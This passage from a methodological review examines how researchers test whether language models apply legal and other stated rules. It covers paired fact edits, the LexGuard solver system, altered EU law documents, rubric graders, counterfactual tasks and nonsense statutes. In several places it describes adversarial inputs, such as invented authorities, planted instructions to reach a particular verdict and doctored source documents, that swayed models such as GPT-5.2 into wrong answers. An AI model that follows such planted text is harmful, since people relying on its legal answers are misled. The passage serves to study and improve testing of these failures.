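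The strongest models scored between 98% and 100% on these single-country questions, partly because Yang and colleagues kept only questions on which three leading models had agreed, which lawyers then reviewed. Scores were much lower when a model had to match each of three countries to its outcome from one list. GPT-5.6 matched all three in 43.7% of cases, and Claude Opus 4.8 in 86.9%. Yang and colleagues take this as a sign that models confuse legal systems. But a model that mixed up two countries would usually still get the third right, and when GPT-5.6 failed, it seems to have got nearly everything wrong. A problem with its answer format might explain this better.

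When a prompt includes the text of the law, a model doesn't need to recall it, but it may be unclear whether the model should rely on that text. Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophants in the Courtroom*, gave models documents of European Union law and altered details such as a date or the scope of a provision, so that the documents supported a wrong answer. The prompt allowed the models to disregard misleading material, but they tended to rely on it anyway, and larger models did so more.

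Molfetta and colleagues count following the altered text as a failure, and it would be one for a lawyer relying on a faulty database. In a test of rule application, it would be the correct response, provided the prompt had said to treat the text as the law. Researchers who make that instruction clear can change a few words of a statute while keeping the question fixed, or write a statute that no model has seen.

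## Paired edits that should and should not change the answer

To test whether a model notices a single condition of a rule, researchers can pair each case with an edited version and record in advance whether the correct answer should change. Swapping one treaty article for another can't show this because it changes the whole question. Chen and colleagues built 8,000 such pairs from Chinese criminal law for *Which Changes Matter?*. They labelled each edit by its effect on the answer and by the part of the reasoning it targets, such as the governing rule, the reading of the facts or the final conclusion.

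They look for four kinds of failure. The table illustrates each one with a variation on a real drug sale that they use to explain their method. (The variations themselves do not come from their dataset.)

| Failure | Original | Edited version | Should the answer change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responding to extra-legal traits | The seller left school after junior high | The seller has a university degree | No |
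| Instability under harmless rewording | He delivered 2 grams of methamphetamine after receiving 1,000 yuan | The buyer paid 1,000 yuan, and he then handed over 2 grams of methamphetamine | No |
| Being swayed by slanted framing | The facts alone | The same facts, plus an invented ruling that every drug sale counts as smuggling | No |
| Failing to tell material from immaterial changes | He sold 2 grams | He sold 20 grams | Yes, from at most three years in prison to at least seven |

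The last pair needs a companion pair in which the amount rises from 2 grams to 3. This edit looks similar, but the amount stays below the 10-gram threshold, so the answer should not change.

### Results for GPT-5.2

Chen and colleagues compared several models on ordinary cases, but they report results for edited cases only for OpenAI's GPT-5.2, in four set-ups. The first three use different prompts, and the fourth is LexGuard, their proposed remedy, which combines GPT-5.2 with a formal solver. In each set-up, the answer is a list of the applicable articles of law. The misleading additions include invented authorities and instructions to reach a particular verdict.

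| Set-up | All articles right after a material edit | Same articles after a misleading addition | Right choice among similar articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 69.1% | 5.7% | 58.6% |
| Prompt with legal reasoning steps | 70.8% | 4.0% | 55.8% |
| Prompt with worked examples | 73.6% | 7.4% | 62.5% |
| LexGuard | 77.0% | 26.0% | 88.7% |

GPT-5.2's results on the two kinds of edits aren't comparable because the edits were made to different cases. It handled most material edits correctly, but these were made to short fact patterns of about 135 Chinese characters, with fewer than two applicable articles on average. When misleading additions should have left its answer unchanged, it changed the answer about 94% of the time. Those additions were made to much longer real cases with four or five applicable articles, and adding or dropping any one article counts as a changed answer.

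GPT-5.2 might also have given a different list if asked the same question twice, and the experiment has no baseline for this. The published scores imply that, with the plain prompt, it listed every article correctly in only about 2% of the real cases before the misleading text was added, so there were few fully correct answers for the attack to spoil.

The size of LexGuard's advantage is also uncertain. In the test on similar articles, LexGuard's scores fit a total of 62 cases (or a multiple of 62) and the plain prompt's fit 391, so the two can't have been tested on the same set of cases. In the test with misleading additions, according to the summary, LexGuard was right both before and after the addition in 15.7% of pairs. But in the breakdown by type of attack, its accuracy after the addition is never above 5.7%.

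Chen and colleagues report a combined "bias magnitude" of 0.09 for the plain prompt and 0.02 for LexGuard. They give no separate score for extra-legal traits such as gender or wealth, so these figures don't show how often changing a defendant's gender changed the answer.

### Letting a solver check the conditions

LexGuard leaves the reading to language models and gives the logic to Z3, a program that determines whether a set of formal conditions can all hold at once. It works in five steps:

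1. Language models translate each article into logical conditions. Automatic checks look for contradictions and test the conditions on known cases.
2. Two agents (language models with assigned roles) read the case, one as prosecutor and one as defence lawyer. Each extracts facts and proposes articles.
3. A language model converts the facts into fixed fields, such as the action and the quantity of drugs.
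4. Z3 discards any article whose conditions the facts don't meet. If some of the facts or articles conflict, it identifies the conflicting items so that the models can revise them.
5. A language model writes the judgment from the articles that remain.

For a case x and a prison sentence of y months, each clause of an article has the form

A(x) ∧ C(x) ⇒ L ≤ y ≤ U.

A stands for the article's general conditions and C for the clause's specific conditions. If x meets both, the sentence must be between L and U.

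In the drug case, Gong Qiang sold 2 grams of methamphetamine. Z3 tries the clauses in order of severity. The clauses for large quantities, medium quantities, and small quantities with serious circumstances all fail. Only the clause for a small quantity without serious circumstances fits, and it allows at most three years. In *Towards Trustworthy Legal AI through LLM Agents and Formal Reasoning*, Chen, Cai and colleagues (2025) applied an earlier version of the system to the same case, and it proposed two years. The court had imposed one year and two months. Both sentences fall within the permitted range, so the clause doesn't determine which is better.

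No condition mentions the defendant's gender or education, so the Z3 solver's result can't depend on them once the facts are in their fields. If the quantity field changes from 2 to 20 grams, a different clause applies. The solver therefore behaves like the rule checker in Dana's deposit dispute. The system's improvement over a simple prompt also seems to come from Z3. On real cases, F1 for the articles that define specific offences was 79.0 with the full system, 69.9 with plain GPT-5.2, and 61.0 with the agents but no Z3.

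### Misread facts

Z3 checks whether the extracted facts meet the conditions, but it can't check whether the language models extracted them correctly. In the case text that Chen and colleagues print as the system's input, police arrested Gong on 7 November 2019 and he confessed. But the prosecutor agent wrote that he surrendered at a police station, and the defence agent wrote that he turned himself in. Z3 then accepted voluntary surrender as a ground for a lighter sentence.

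The same example appears to contain a mistake in the other direction. The printed text mentions earlier administrative detentions and compulsory drug treatment, but no earlier criminal sentence. Both agents still reported previous convictions, and the system classified Gong as a recidivist, which calls for a heavier sentence. Every logical step was valid, but two of the four articles in the final judgment rest on facts the printed case doesn't support.

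The two agents made the same errors here, although giving them opposing roles is supposed to expose such errors. One of the printed prompts for the defence agent tells it to support the prosecution's position. Another prompt tells the model to choose "the most reasonable default" when the case lacks information. If Dana's file didn't give the date of the email, such a system might assume a date and then correctly calculate the days of notice from it.

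The solver therefore moves the problem to the extraction step, where it is easier to inspect. A lawyer can spot an error in a field such as "voluntary surrender: true" by checking the case file, which is much easier than finding the same error inside a neural network. Testers can also apply paired edits to the extraction step alone. Changing the defendant's gender should not change any relevant field, and changing an arrest to a surrender should change only the fields about surrender.

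The translation of the law can also go wrong. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their system covers only statutes and can't fully capture deliberately vague provisions, such as a requirement of "reasonable notice".

### Edited facts in tort cases and edited European law

A model's explanation should also change when a relevant fact does. Venkateshwar Reddy Jambula tested this in *FACET* (2026) by editing the facts of US tort cases, which concern harms such as injuries from an accident. If a model cites a driver's speeding as a reason for liability, it should stop doing so when an edit has the driver keeping to the limit. According to *Cited but Not Consulted*, the models' accounts of which factors mattered changed for moderately "canonical" factors but not for highly canonical ones.

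If "canonical" means standard for that type of case, models may list the textbook factors regardless of the facts, much as they name the article in the question regardless of the verdict. But the result concerns the explanations, and a model could change its verdict correctly while still giving an explanation that no longer fits.

Molfetta and colleagues altered European Union documents so that they supported wrong answers. They used 1,127 multiple-choice questions about how one act affects another, for instance by repealing it or extending its validity. Each question has four options, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time. The table shows accuracy for four of their seven models.

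| Model | No documents | True documents | Altered documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | 46.7% | 68.0% | 31.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 50.1% | 86.1% | 20.3% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 62.6% | 92.5% | 13.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.5% | 97.5% | 14.0% |

Scores below 25% mean that the altered documents led the models to particular wrong answers. The altered documents misled Llama-3.1 8B the least, but it also gained the least from true documents. It may have been misled less partly because it reads less well, rather than because it is better at judging which sources to trust.

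Only some of the alterations changed the law as presented. Others just added tangential information that suggested a wrong interpretation, and a model should ignore that information even if told to treat the documents as the law. The published accuracy figures combine both kinds, so they don't show whether the models could distinguish them.

Molfetta and colleagues also removed the question from standard law exam items and gave the models only the answer options. Gemini 2.5 Flash still averaged 65.4% across three sets of questions. It may have relied on typical features of correct options, or memorised these public questions in training. Either way, a good score on such items doesn't show that a model applied the law to the question.

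### A written rubric as the rule

Outside law, developers often use one language model to grade another's answers against a rubric, a written list of criteria. A criterion for medical advice might require the answer to name a suitable drug and the correct starting dose. Whether an answer passes that criterion should depend only on whether it names both. The rubric is therefore a stated rule, and researchers can use paired edits to test whether the grader applies it.

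In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) sampled 500 conversations from HealthBench, a collection of health questions with criteria written by clinicians. For each conversation, a small model, Mistral-7B, wrote one answer meant to satisfy a particular criterion and another meant to violate it. Another small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, then graded both. This produced 493 usable pairs.

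| Result | Pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the satisfying answer and failed the violating one | 186 | 37.7% |
| Did the opposite | 88 | 17.8% |
| Passed both | 107 | 21.7% |
| Failed both | 112 | 22.7% |

The verdict therefore stayed the same in 219 pairs, or 44.4%. (The paper's text gives 39.6%, which doesn't match its own counts.) Counting each answer separately, the grader passed 59% of the satisfying answers and 40% of the violating ones. About 60% of its verdicts were right, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

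Bagaria and colleagues looked for other explanations of the verdicts by training classifiers to predict them from the text of the criterion alone. The classifiers' balanced accuracy, which averages accuracy on passes and on fails, was between 80% and 88%. Failing grades tended to occur with longer criteria and those containing words such as "not" and "fail", and passes with criteria that used affirmative verbs to describe what a good answer does.

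Bagaria and colleagues see this as consistent with shortcut learning, in which the grader responds to the wording of the criterion instead of checking the answer. But a perfect grader's verdicts would also be partly predictable from the criterion, because some criteria are harder to meet. For example, a long criterion may require several things, and weak answers will often miss one. Bagaria and colleagues acknowledge that they have not established what causes the verdicts. Training the same classifiers on clinicians' grades would help, because the automatic grader's shortcuts could not explain any predictability in those grades.

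The paired answers don't clearly show that the grader relied on the criterion's wording either. A grader that looked only at the criterion would always give both answers the same verdict, so it couldn't produce the 88 reversals in the wrong direction. A grader that passed satisfying answers at random 59% of the time and violating answers 40% of the time would give both answers the same verdict in about 48% of pairs, slightly more than the real grader did. Much of the failure could therefore be inconsistency. The listed settings for all model queries include substantial randomness, and grading the same answer twice would have shown how much this affected the verdicts.

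Another test kept the answers fixed and used Mistral-7B to reverse the criterion. The grader changed its verdict as expected for only 16.8% of Gemma's answers and 32.2% of Llama's. Most of the other answers failed under both versions of the criterion, including 82.4% of Gemma's.

These results are a good reason to check this grader before relying on it. They are much weaker evidence about current graders, because Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct is small and dates from 2024. A stronger model might read both the answers and the criteria far more reliably.

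### When the edit itself goes wrong

An answer can correctly fail both a criterion and its reversed version. For example, if a criterion requires the answer to recommend a vaccine and the reversed version requires it to advise against the vaccine, an answer that never mentions the vaccine should fail both. The correct verdict is guaranteed to change only if the reversed criterion accepts exactly the answers that the original rejects. Bagaria and colleagues inspected the reversed criteria by hand but don't describe checking for this condition.

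An edit can also make a text unnatural. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), a study of whether models' explanations help people predict the models' behaviour, warns that tests which insert random words can produce incoherent text. It also notes that the strongest models increasingly resist simple biasing cues, so a model that keeps its answer after crude edits may still wrongly change it after subtler ones.

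In the 2025 version of their work, Chen and colleagues created material edits by inserting text that triggers a known article. A model could learn to match the stock phrase "voluntarily surrendered" with Article 67 without understanding either. A better test would include a companion edit such as "he was on his way to surrender voluntarily when police arrested him", where similar wording appears but a lawyer would have to decide whether the condition holds. An edit stating that he had refused to surrender voluntarily would provide a clear negative.

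Edits may also change more than the researcher intended. In the example record from *Which Changes Matter?*, one edit to a bribery case adds an intermediary, a corrupt purpose and a voluntary surrender. The listed effect is that Article 67, on surrender, now applies. A model could get this right by noticing the surrender and ignoring everything else. In the results for LexGuard, the correct answer changed in 55% of the cases labelled "noise" and 42% of those labelled "expression", although neither kind of edit should change it on its own. Combined edits like the one in the bribery case may explain these changes.

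Wang and colleagues used a model to write the edits for their pairs of guilty and innocent defendants, and gave it rules to prevent such problems. The model had to change only one element of the offence and replace any sentence that contradicted the new version. If the defendant had committed the crime several times, the edit had to cover every act that would be enough for a conviction. Without this last rule, an edit might explain away only one of three drug sales, leaving a guilty defendant labelled innocent. Edits to Dana's file need the same care. If a researcher changes the email's date to 5 April but leaves a sentence saying that Dana gave 45 days' notice, neither verdict is clearly wrong.

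*AFL-Law* tests whether models' verdicts on 100 Indian Supreme Court cases stay the same in English, Hindi, Chinese and Spanish. It treats translation as an edit that should not change the answer. But translation can alter a legal term, so if a verdict changes, a bilingual lawyer would need to check that the translated facts still meet the same conditions.

Finally, experts may disagree about the correct answer. Chen and colleagues list attributes of the victim among the irrelevant details, but a victim's age can determine which offence someone has committed. The defendant's age can matter too, and LexGuard itself has a field for defendants under 18. Changing an age from 19 to 17 may therefore change the answer, although changing it from 45 to 50 usually doesn't. Lawyers could answer both versions of each case without knowing which is the original, and researchers could keep only the pairs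 on which the lawyers agree.

*OpenExempt* (2026) avoids most of this disagreement by computing its answers. It generates both problems and solutions from the US Bankruptcy Code, so a tester can add a distracting statement and still know the right answer. Across 13 models, performance fell sharply when the problems required longer reasoning or contained distracting statements. The approach works only where a programmer can state the law's conditions precisely.

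## Invented rules and newly written cases

A model that answers correctly under a real law may have memorized that law, as GPT-5 may have done in the car accident case. A model that relies on memory will give wrong answers once a legislature amends the law. To rule out memory, researchers write a rule or a case that the model can't have been trained on. They can put the invented rule in a language model's prompt, which they couldn't do with Bench-Capon's networks.

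### A deposit rule with one condition reversed

Suppose another town copies the deposit rule from Dana's town but reverses the time limit. Tenants now get their deposit back only if they gave written notice less than 30 days before leaving and owe no rent. Four tenants, including Dana, gave notice by email and owe nothing. The table shows who gets the deposit according to three programs. One applies the new rule, one applies the usual rule from memory regardless of the text, and one searches for the words "kept a copy".

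| Tenant's file | New rule | Usual rule from memory | Surface cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 days' notice, "kept a copy" (Dana) | Landlord | Tenant | Tenant |
| 45 days' notice, no such words | Landlord | Tenant | Landlord |
| 10 days' notice, "kept a copy" | Tenant | Landlord | Tenant |
| 10 days' notice, no such words | Tenant | Landlord | Landlord |

If a model answers "tenant" in Dana's case, it isn't applying the new rule, but that answer alone doesn't show whether it used memory or the cue. The four files together do, because the program that applies the rule gets all four right, the phrase matcher gets two, and the program that relies on memory gets none. A program that failed to interpret the rule and guessed would also get about two right on average, so a score far below half over many such cases points to memory of the usual rule rather than confusion.

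### Nonsense statutes

*Can GPT-3 Perform Statutory Reasoning?* (Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2023) tested text-davinci-003, at the time the most capable version of OpenAI's GPT-3. The first tests used SARA, a public set of questions about nine lightly edited sections of the US tax code. GPT-3's best score on 100 yes-or-no questions was 71%, compared with 50% for guessing.

GPT-3 had clearly seen the tax code in training, since it correctly named eight of the nine sections when given their text. But it recalled their contents poorly. When asked about one paragraph without its text, it described a garbled version of the next paragraph. With the best-scoring prompt, removing the statute lowered accuracy from 71% to 38%, so memory alone can't explain the 71%. With a prompt containing ten worked examples, however, GPT-3 scored 57% with or without the statute.

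To rule out memorization completely, the researchers generated statutes from nonsense words. In one, a "rolang" is any "soultratessly" or any "parkinse". Section 1001(b) defines a soultratessly as any "oxideney" or any "chastiles", and section 1001(c) defines a parkinse as any "portle" or any "frestes". The model is told that Alexis is a portle and must decide whether section 1001(b) applies to Alexis. The section doesn't apply, because portles come under section 1001(c).

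GPT-3 answered 78% of such questions correctly, and between 66% and 77% when the statutes had more terms or more levels. The correct answer to half the questions was "no", and nearly all of GPT-3's errors were "yes" answers. The researchers also rewrote each statute as plain numbered sentences with the same meaning. Accuracy was about 73% in both formats, so the statutory layout didn't explain the errors.

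Two worked examples in the prompt raised GPT-3's accuracy to 100% on the simplest statutes and 81% on the most complex. So GPT-3 could follow the simple definitions, at least after seeing examples. The examples may also have clarified the question. Alexis is a rolang, and section 1001(b) is part of the definition of a rolang, so a reader could loosely think that the section "applies" to her. Because the examples showed both what "apply" meant and how to check it, it is hard to tell which helped.

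### Newer models on tax law

Nobody appears to have published a rerun of the nonsense statutes on current models, but several researchers have returned to SARA. *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning* (Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2025) uses SARA's 100 tax calculations, which the GPT-3 experiment had left out because GPT-3 handled large numbers badly. With the statutes in the prompt, GPT-5 calculated the tax correctly to the nearest dollar in 76 cases, DeepSeek-R1 in 74, o3 in 56 and GPT-4.1 in 48. DeepSeek-R1 has reached about 92% accuracy on the yes-or-no questions.

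This is a large improvement, but SARA has been online since 2020, so newer models may have trained on its questions. Kordjamshidi, Aslan and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *Reasoners or Translators?* by having models pick the original wording of a SARA case from a list that also contained paraphrases. They corrected for models' tendency to favour certain positions in the list, and concluded that contamination, meaning test material in the training data, has inflated some scores. The test isn't conclusive, because a language model wrote the paraphrases, so another model might pick out the original by its different style without having seen it in training.

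SARA+, a set of new versions of the SARA test, checks more directly whether models apply the statute. In one version, the cases stay the same but the numbers in the statute change, so a model that uses the real amounts from memory will calculate the wrong tax. In another, the statute stays the same and the numbers in the cases change by up to 30%. A third changes both. SARA includes a translation of its statutes into Prolog, a logic programming language, so a computer can calculate the new correct answers.

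Changing the numbers in a statute leaves the calculation about as hard as before, so if a model does worse with the new numbers, difficulty is unlikely to be the reason. Kordjamshidi and colleagues report that language models working alone were less stable under such changes than systems in which a model translates the case into Prolog and a solver calculates the answer. But the comparison favours the solver, because it gets the changed statute already written as code, while the language model has to read it.

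### Familiar tasks with a changed assumption

Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, applied the same idea outside law. They describe a task as a function that turns an input into an answer under certain background conditions, which for addition include the number base. For example, 27 + 35 is 62 in the usual base 10 but 63 in base 9, where 7 + 5 is written 13. A model that has learned a general method of addition should do about as well in both bases.

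They tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude and PaLM-2 on 11 tasks. The table gives some results for GPT-4, the strongest of the four, when prompted to think step by step. The last column shows how often it passed a simpler test of whether it understood the new conditions, such as naming the number after a given one in base 9.

| Task | Change | Usual conditions | Changed conditions | Understood the change |
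|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-digit addition | Base 9 | 98.2% | 38.6% | 90.0% |
| Working out what a program does | List positions start at 1, not 0 | 73.5% | 24.8% | 90.9% |
| Deciding whether a chess opening is legal | Knights and bishops swap places | 87.8% | 53.6% | 100% |
| Drawing conclusions from premises | Premises contradict common sense | 98.8% | 82.7% | 97.4% |

The comprehension check addresses the objection that the model never understood the instruction. In the chess task, GPT-4 always identified the starting positions of the knights and bishops correctly, yet it judged the legality of openings barely better than chance. The last task most resembles legal work, because lawyers must also reason from rules that may seem wrong. GPT-4 lost the least accuracy on that task, but this result may overstate its ability. The researchers made some premises false by replacing a word, so a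 model could reverse the replacement and solve the familiar version.

Another objection is that the changed tasks are harder. Wu and colleagues admit that an objective measure of difficulty may not exist. Sums in base 9 tend to have more digits than in base 10, for example, and base 11 needs an extra symbol. But difficulty doesn't easily explain the pattern across bases. GPT-4 scored 60% in base 8 and 74% in base 16, higher than in bases 9 and 11, even though those are closer to 10. Programmers often use bases 8 and 16, so GPT-4 had probably seen them far more often in training.

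Worked examples helped here too. Including 16 in the prompt raised GPT-4's accuracy in base 9 from 39% to 88%, compared with almost 100% in base 10. Wu and colleagues emphasise the remaining gap, but the gain is just as important, because a model that could only recite sums from memory would not have improved so much. They also accept that a model can reason and recite at the same time.

These models are now several generations old, and current ones are unlikely to struggle with addition in base 9, although *On the Eligibility of LLMs for Counterfactual Reasoning* (2025) still includes the task. *How Well Do LLMs Understand Drug Mechanisms?* (2025) altered facts about how drugs work. Models including OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini did worse when the altered fact was only indirectly connected to the drug in the question. They did considerably better when the prompt supplied the background facts,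 and o3 and o4-mini then showed the smallest gap between direct and indirect changes. So at least some of the difficulty without those facts came from having to recall them, not from reasoning with an altered fact.

### Separating memory from difficulty

Similar controls would show why a model failed on the reversed deposit rule:

- Ask what the rule requires, for instance whether 45 days' notice is too much. A wrong answer means that the model misread the rule.
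- Ask about the same files without giving any rule. The answers show what the model assumes by default.
- Change the limit from 30 days to 20 without reversing it. This rule is just as new, but it agrees with the usual one about notices of 10 and 45 days. A model that fails here too has a problem with more than the reversal.
- Keep the reversed rule but replace "tenant", "notice" and "deposit" with nonsense words. The logic is the same, but there is no usual rule to remember. If the model succeeds with the nonsense words and fails with the ordinary ones, memory is the likely cause.

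Wrong answers can also show whether a model used the familiar rule instead of the stated one. The tester can check how many of the wrong answers in base 9 would be correct in base 10, and whether the wrong amounts under the altered tax statutes match the tax due under the real law. A model that only struggles with arithmetic would rarely produce exactly those amounts. The tester should also leave out cases where both rules give the same answer, such as 21 + 34, which is 55 in both bases.

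### Puzzles about lying witnesses

*Parameterized Argumentation-based Reasoning Tasks for Benchmarking Generative Language Models* (Steging, Renooij and Verheij, 2025) generates new questions automatically to avoid ones that models have memorised. Each puzzle begins with the rule that the model should believe a witness unless someone testifies that the witness is lying. Alice then testifies that the train is late, Bob testifies that Alice is lying, and so on. The model has to decide whether to believe Alice.

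In the simplest puzzles, the witnesses form a chain, each accusing the one before. If Bob accuses Alice and nobody accuses Bob, the model should not believe Alice. If Charlie then accuses Bob, Bob's accusation fails and the model should believe Alice. In a chain, the model should therefore answer "yes", meaning it believes Alice, when the number of witnesses is odd and "no" when it is even. In the branching puzzles, several chains can lead back to Alice, and the model should believe her only if every accusation against her fails. The researchers made the puzzles harder by adding witnesses, up to 25 in most chains and 15 in the branching puzzles. They also shuffled the order of the statements, which doesn't affect the answer.

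"Yes" was the right answer in only about 9% of the branching puzzles, so the table also gives a correlation score for them (0 is chance, 100 is perfect).

| Model | Chains, accuracy | Branching, accuracy | Branching, correlation | Shuffled, correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 77.3% | 86.8% | 48.7 | 32.3 |
| GPT-4o | 72.3% | 51.8% | 24.2 | 32.4 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 64.6% | 46.5% | 13.6 | 19.4 |
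| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 60.3% | 58.5% | 17.1 | 17.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 58.8% | 33.6% | 9.9 | 7.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 54.4% | 74.6% | 21.1 | 21.5 |

None of these results is good, because always answering "yes" would score 52% on the chains and always answering "no" would score 91% on the branching puzzles. GPT-4o usually treated Alice as truthful, whether or not she was. Its written reasoning tended to start from the first statement and work down, which may explain this. Shuffling the statements made it start with Alice's less often, and its score rose.

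A seventh model, o1-preview, was an early version of OpenAI's models that reason at length before answering. It solved all 75 of the chains it received, and sometimes found the shortcut of checking only whether the number of witnesses was odd. This method is valid for chains, so a program could get a perfect score on them just by counting names, but it doesn't work for branching puzzles. o1-preview solved 91.6% of 262 branching puzzles that GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet had got wrong. Newer reasoning models would probably do better.

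The rule in the prompt is also ambiguous. Read literally, it requires the model to disbelieve Alice as soon as anyone testifies that she is lying, even if that witness is unreliable. A model that read it this way would answer "no" in every puzzle with more than one witness, and would be right in 52% of the chains and about 91% of the branching puzzles. But this reading can't explain most of the errors, because the models usually went wrong by answering "yes", as o1-preview did in all 22 of its errors. A clearer rule would still be better, such as one that counts only testimony from witnesses who should themselves be believed.

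### When a rule's text and purpose conflict

Some rules are hard to apply because their wording and purpose can conflict. Suppose someone bans shoes in an apartment to keep the floor clean. A guest in brand-new shoes breaks the rule as written but doesn't dirty the floor, while a guest with filthy bare feet follows the rule and dirties it anyway. *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models* (Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan, 2026) compared how people and models judge such cases.

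In the main experiment, 115 people and four models (GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini Pro and Llama 3.2 90B) rated on a seven-point scale whether someone had broken a rule. The four rules were about shoes, dogs, vehicles and hunting. In each story, a person violated the rule's text, its purpose, both or neither. Some participants and model runs got stories from a published study, which the models could have seen in training. Others got matching stories that the researchers had written after the models' training data ended. For example, the guide dog in a restaurant that bans dogs became a well-behaved service dog in the new version.

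Text and purpose both affected the ratings of people and all four models, in both the old and new stories. People gave the text slightly less weight in the new stories, although the researchers had expected them to treat the two sets alike. Breaking the text raised people's ratings by about 2.8 points in the new stories, compared with 3.1 in the old ones. All four models shifted in the same direction.

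Nunes and colleagues argue that memorised answers can't explain this, because the new stories weren't available to memorise and nobody had predicted the shift. The second reason is more persuasive, because the new stories are so similar to the old ones that a model could match each to its original and reuse the answer. But that wouldn't explain why the models' answers shifted in the same direction as people's. The evidence is limited, though, because the human shift was small and there were only four rules. The ban on vehicles in a park is also a famous example in legal philosophy, so the models' training data probably included many discussions of it.

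A follow-up tested smaller, newer models, including GPT-5 Mini and Claude 4.5 Haiku, with different instructions and with the rating scale reversed. Text and purpose still affected ratings in every version. The models' average ratings typically correlated with people's at about 0.91, where 1 is a perfect correlation.

Another pair of experiments used time pressure. People who must answer within four seconds rely more on a rule's purpose, and people who must wait 15 seconds rely more on its text. The researchers told the models about these limits, though the limits couldn't affect how long a model took to answer. This didn't change the answers of GPT-4o or Llama. Claude 3 Opus and Gemini Pro changed some answers, but only partly in the way people do. Of the four newer models, two followed the human pattern and two changed in other ways.

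Nunes and colleagues see the human pattern in those two models as a possible sign of memorisation. It could also come from role-play, because some prompts told the model it was a participant in a psychological study. A model simulating a rushed participant's answers might produce the same pattern without having memorised any results.

A final experiment varied how much five reasoning models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, reasoned before answering. The amount of reasoning made no detectable difference for three of them. Claude Sonnet 5 gave the text somewhat less weight the more it reasoned.

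These results are good evidence that models have learned how people judge rule-breaking and can apply what they learned to slightly different cases. They are weaker evidence of whether a model follows a rule correctly, because people can reasonably disagree about the guest with filthy feet, and only the stories in which the rule's text and purpose agree have a clear answer.

### Rules that reasonable readers apply differently

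When careful readers would apply a rule differently, a model's unexpected answer may not be a mistake. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) measured how often such disagreement occurs with rules for AI systems. They adapted 56 rules from the principles Anthropic uses to guide its model Claude. Five open models then judged whether responses in real chatbot conversations complied with each rule.

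For 20 of the 56 rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half the conversations. For the rule that a response must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", this happened in over 85% of them. The researchers measure disagreement by entropy,

D = −Σ P(y) log P(y),

where P(y) is the share of judges who give answer y. With logarithms to base 2, D is 0 when all five judges agree, 0.72 when they split four to one, and 0.97 when they split three to two.

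Disagreement doesn't prove that a rule is ambiguous, since one of the five models may have made a mistake. But He and colleagues found that telling the models how to interpret a rule usually made them agree more. The researchers tested 12 methods based on the ones lawyers use, such as reading a rule narrowly by its text or broadly by its purpose. On the five rules with the most disagreement, the models disagreed most, or nearly so, without this guidance. If the disagreement had come only from careless errors, telling the models which method to use would probably have helped less.

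Rewording the rules also increased agreement. In this experiment, one model judged each conversation using all 12 methods. Average entropy fell from 0.265 to 0.027 when a rule that responses must "discourage and oppose" torture and other cruelty was changed to say that they must not "promote or condone" them. Most people who compared the two versions saw no substantial change in meaning, but the researchers acknowledge a subtle one. A soup recipe arguably breaks the first rule because it does nothing to oppose torture, but it clearly obeys the second. Much of the increase may come from everyday conversations like this, which the second rule makes easy to judge.

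The simplest solution for a test of rule application is to state the method of interpretation in the prompt. The guest with filthy bare feet hasn't broken the shoe ban if the instruction is to apply only its text, but has if the instruction is to apply its purpose. The facts and the ban stay the same, and each instruction has one correct answer, so a model that always gives the most popular human answer will be wrong under one of the two instructions.
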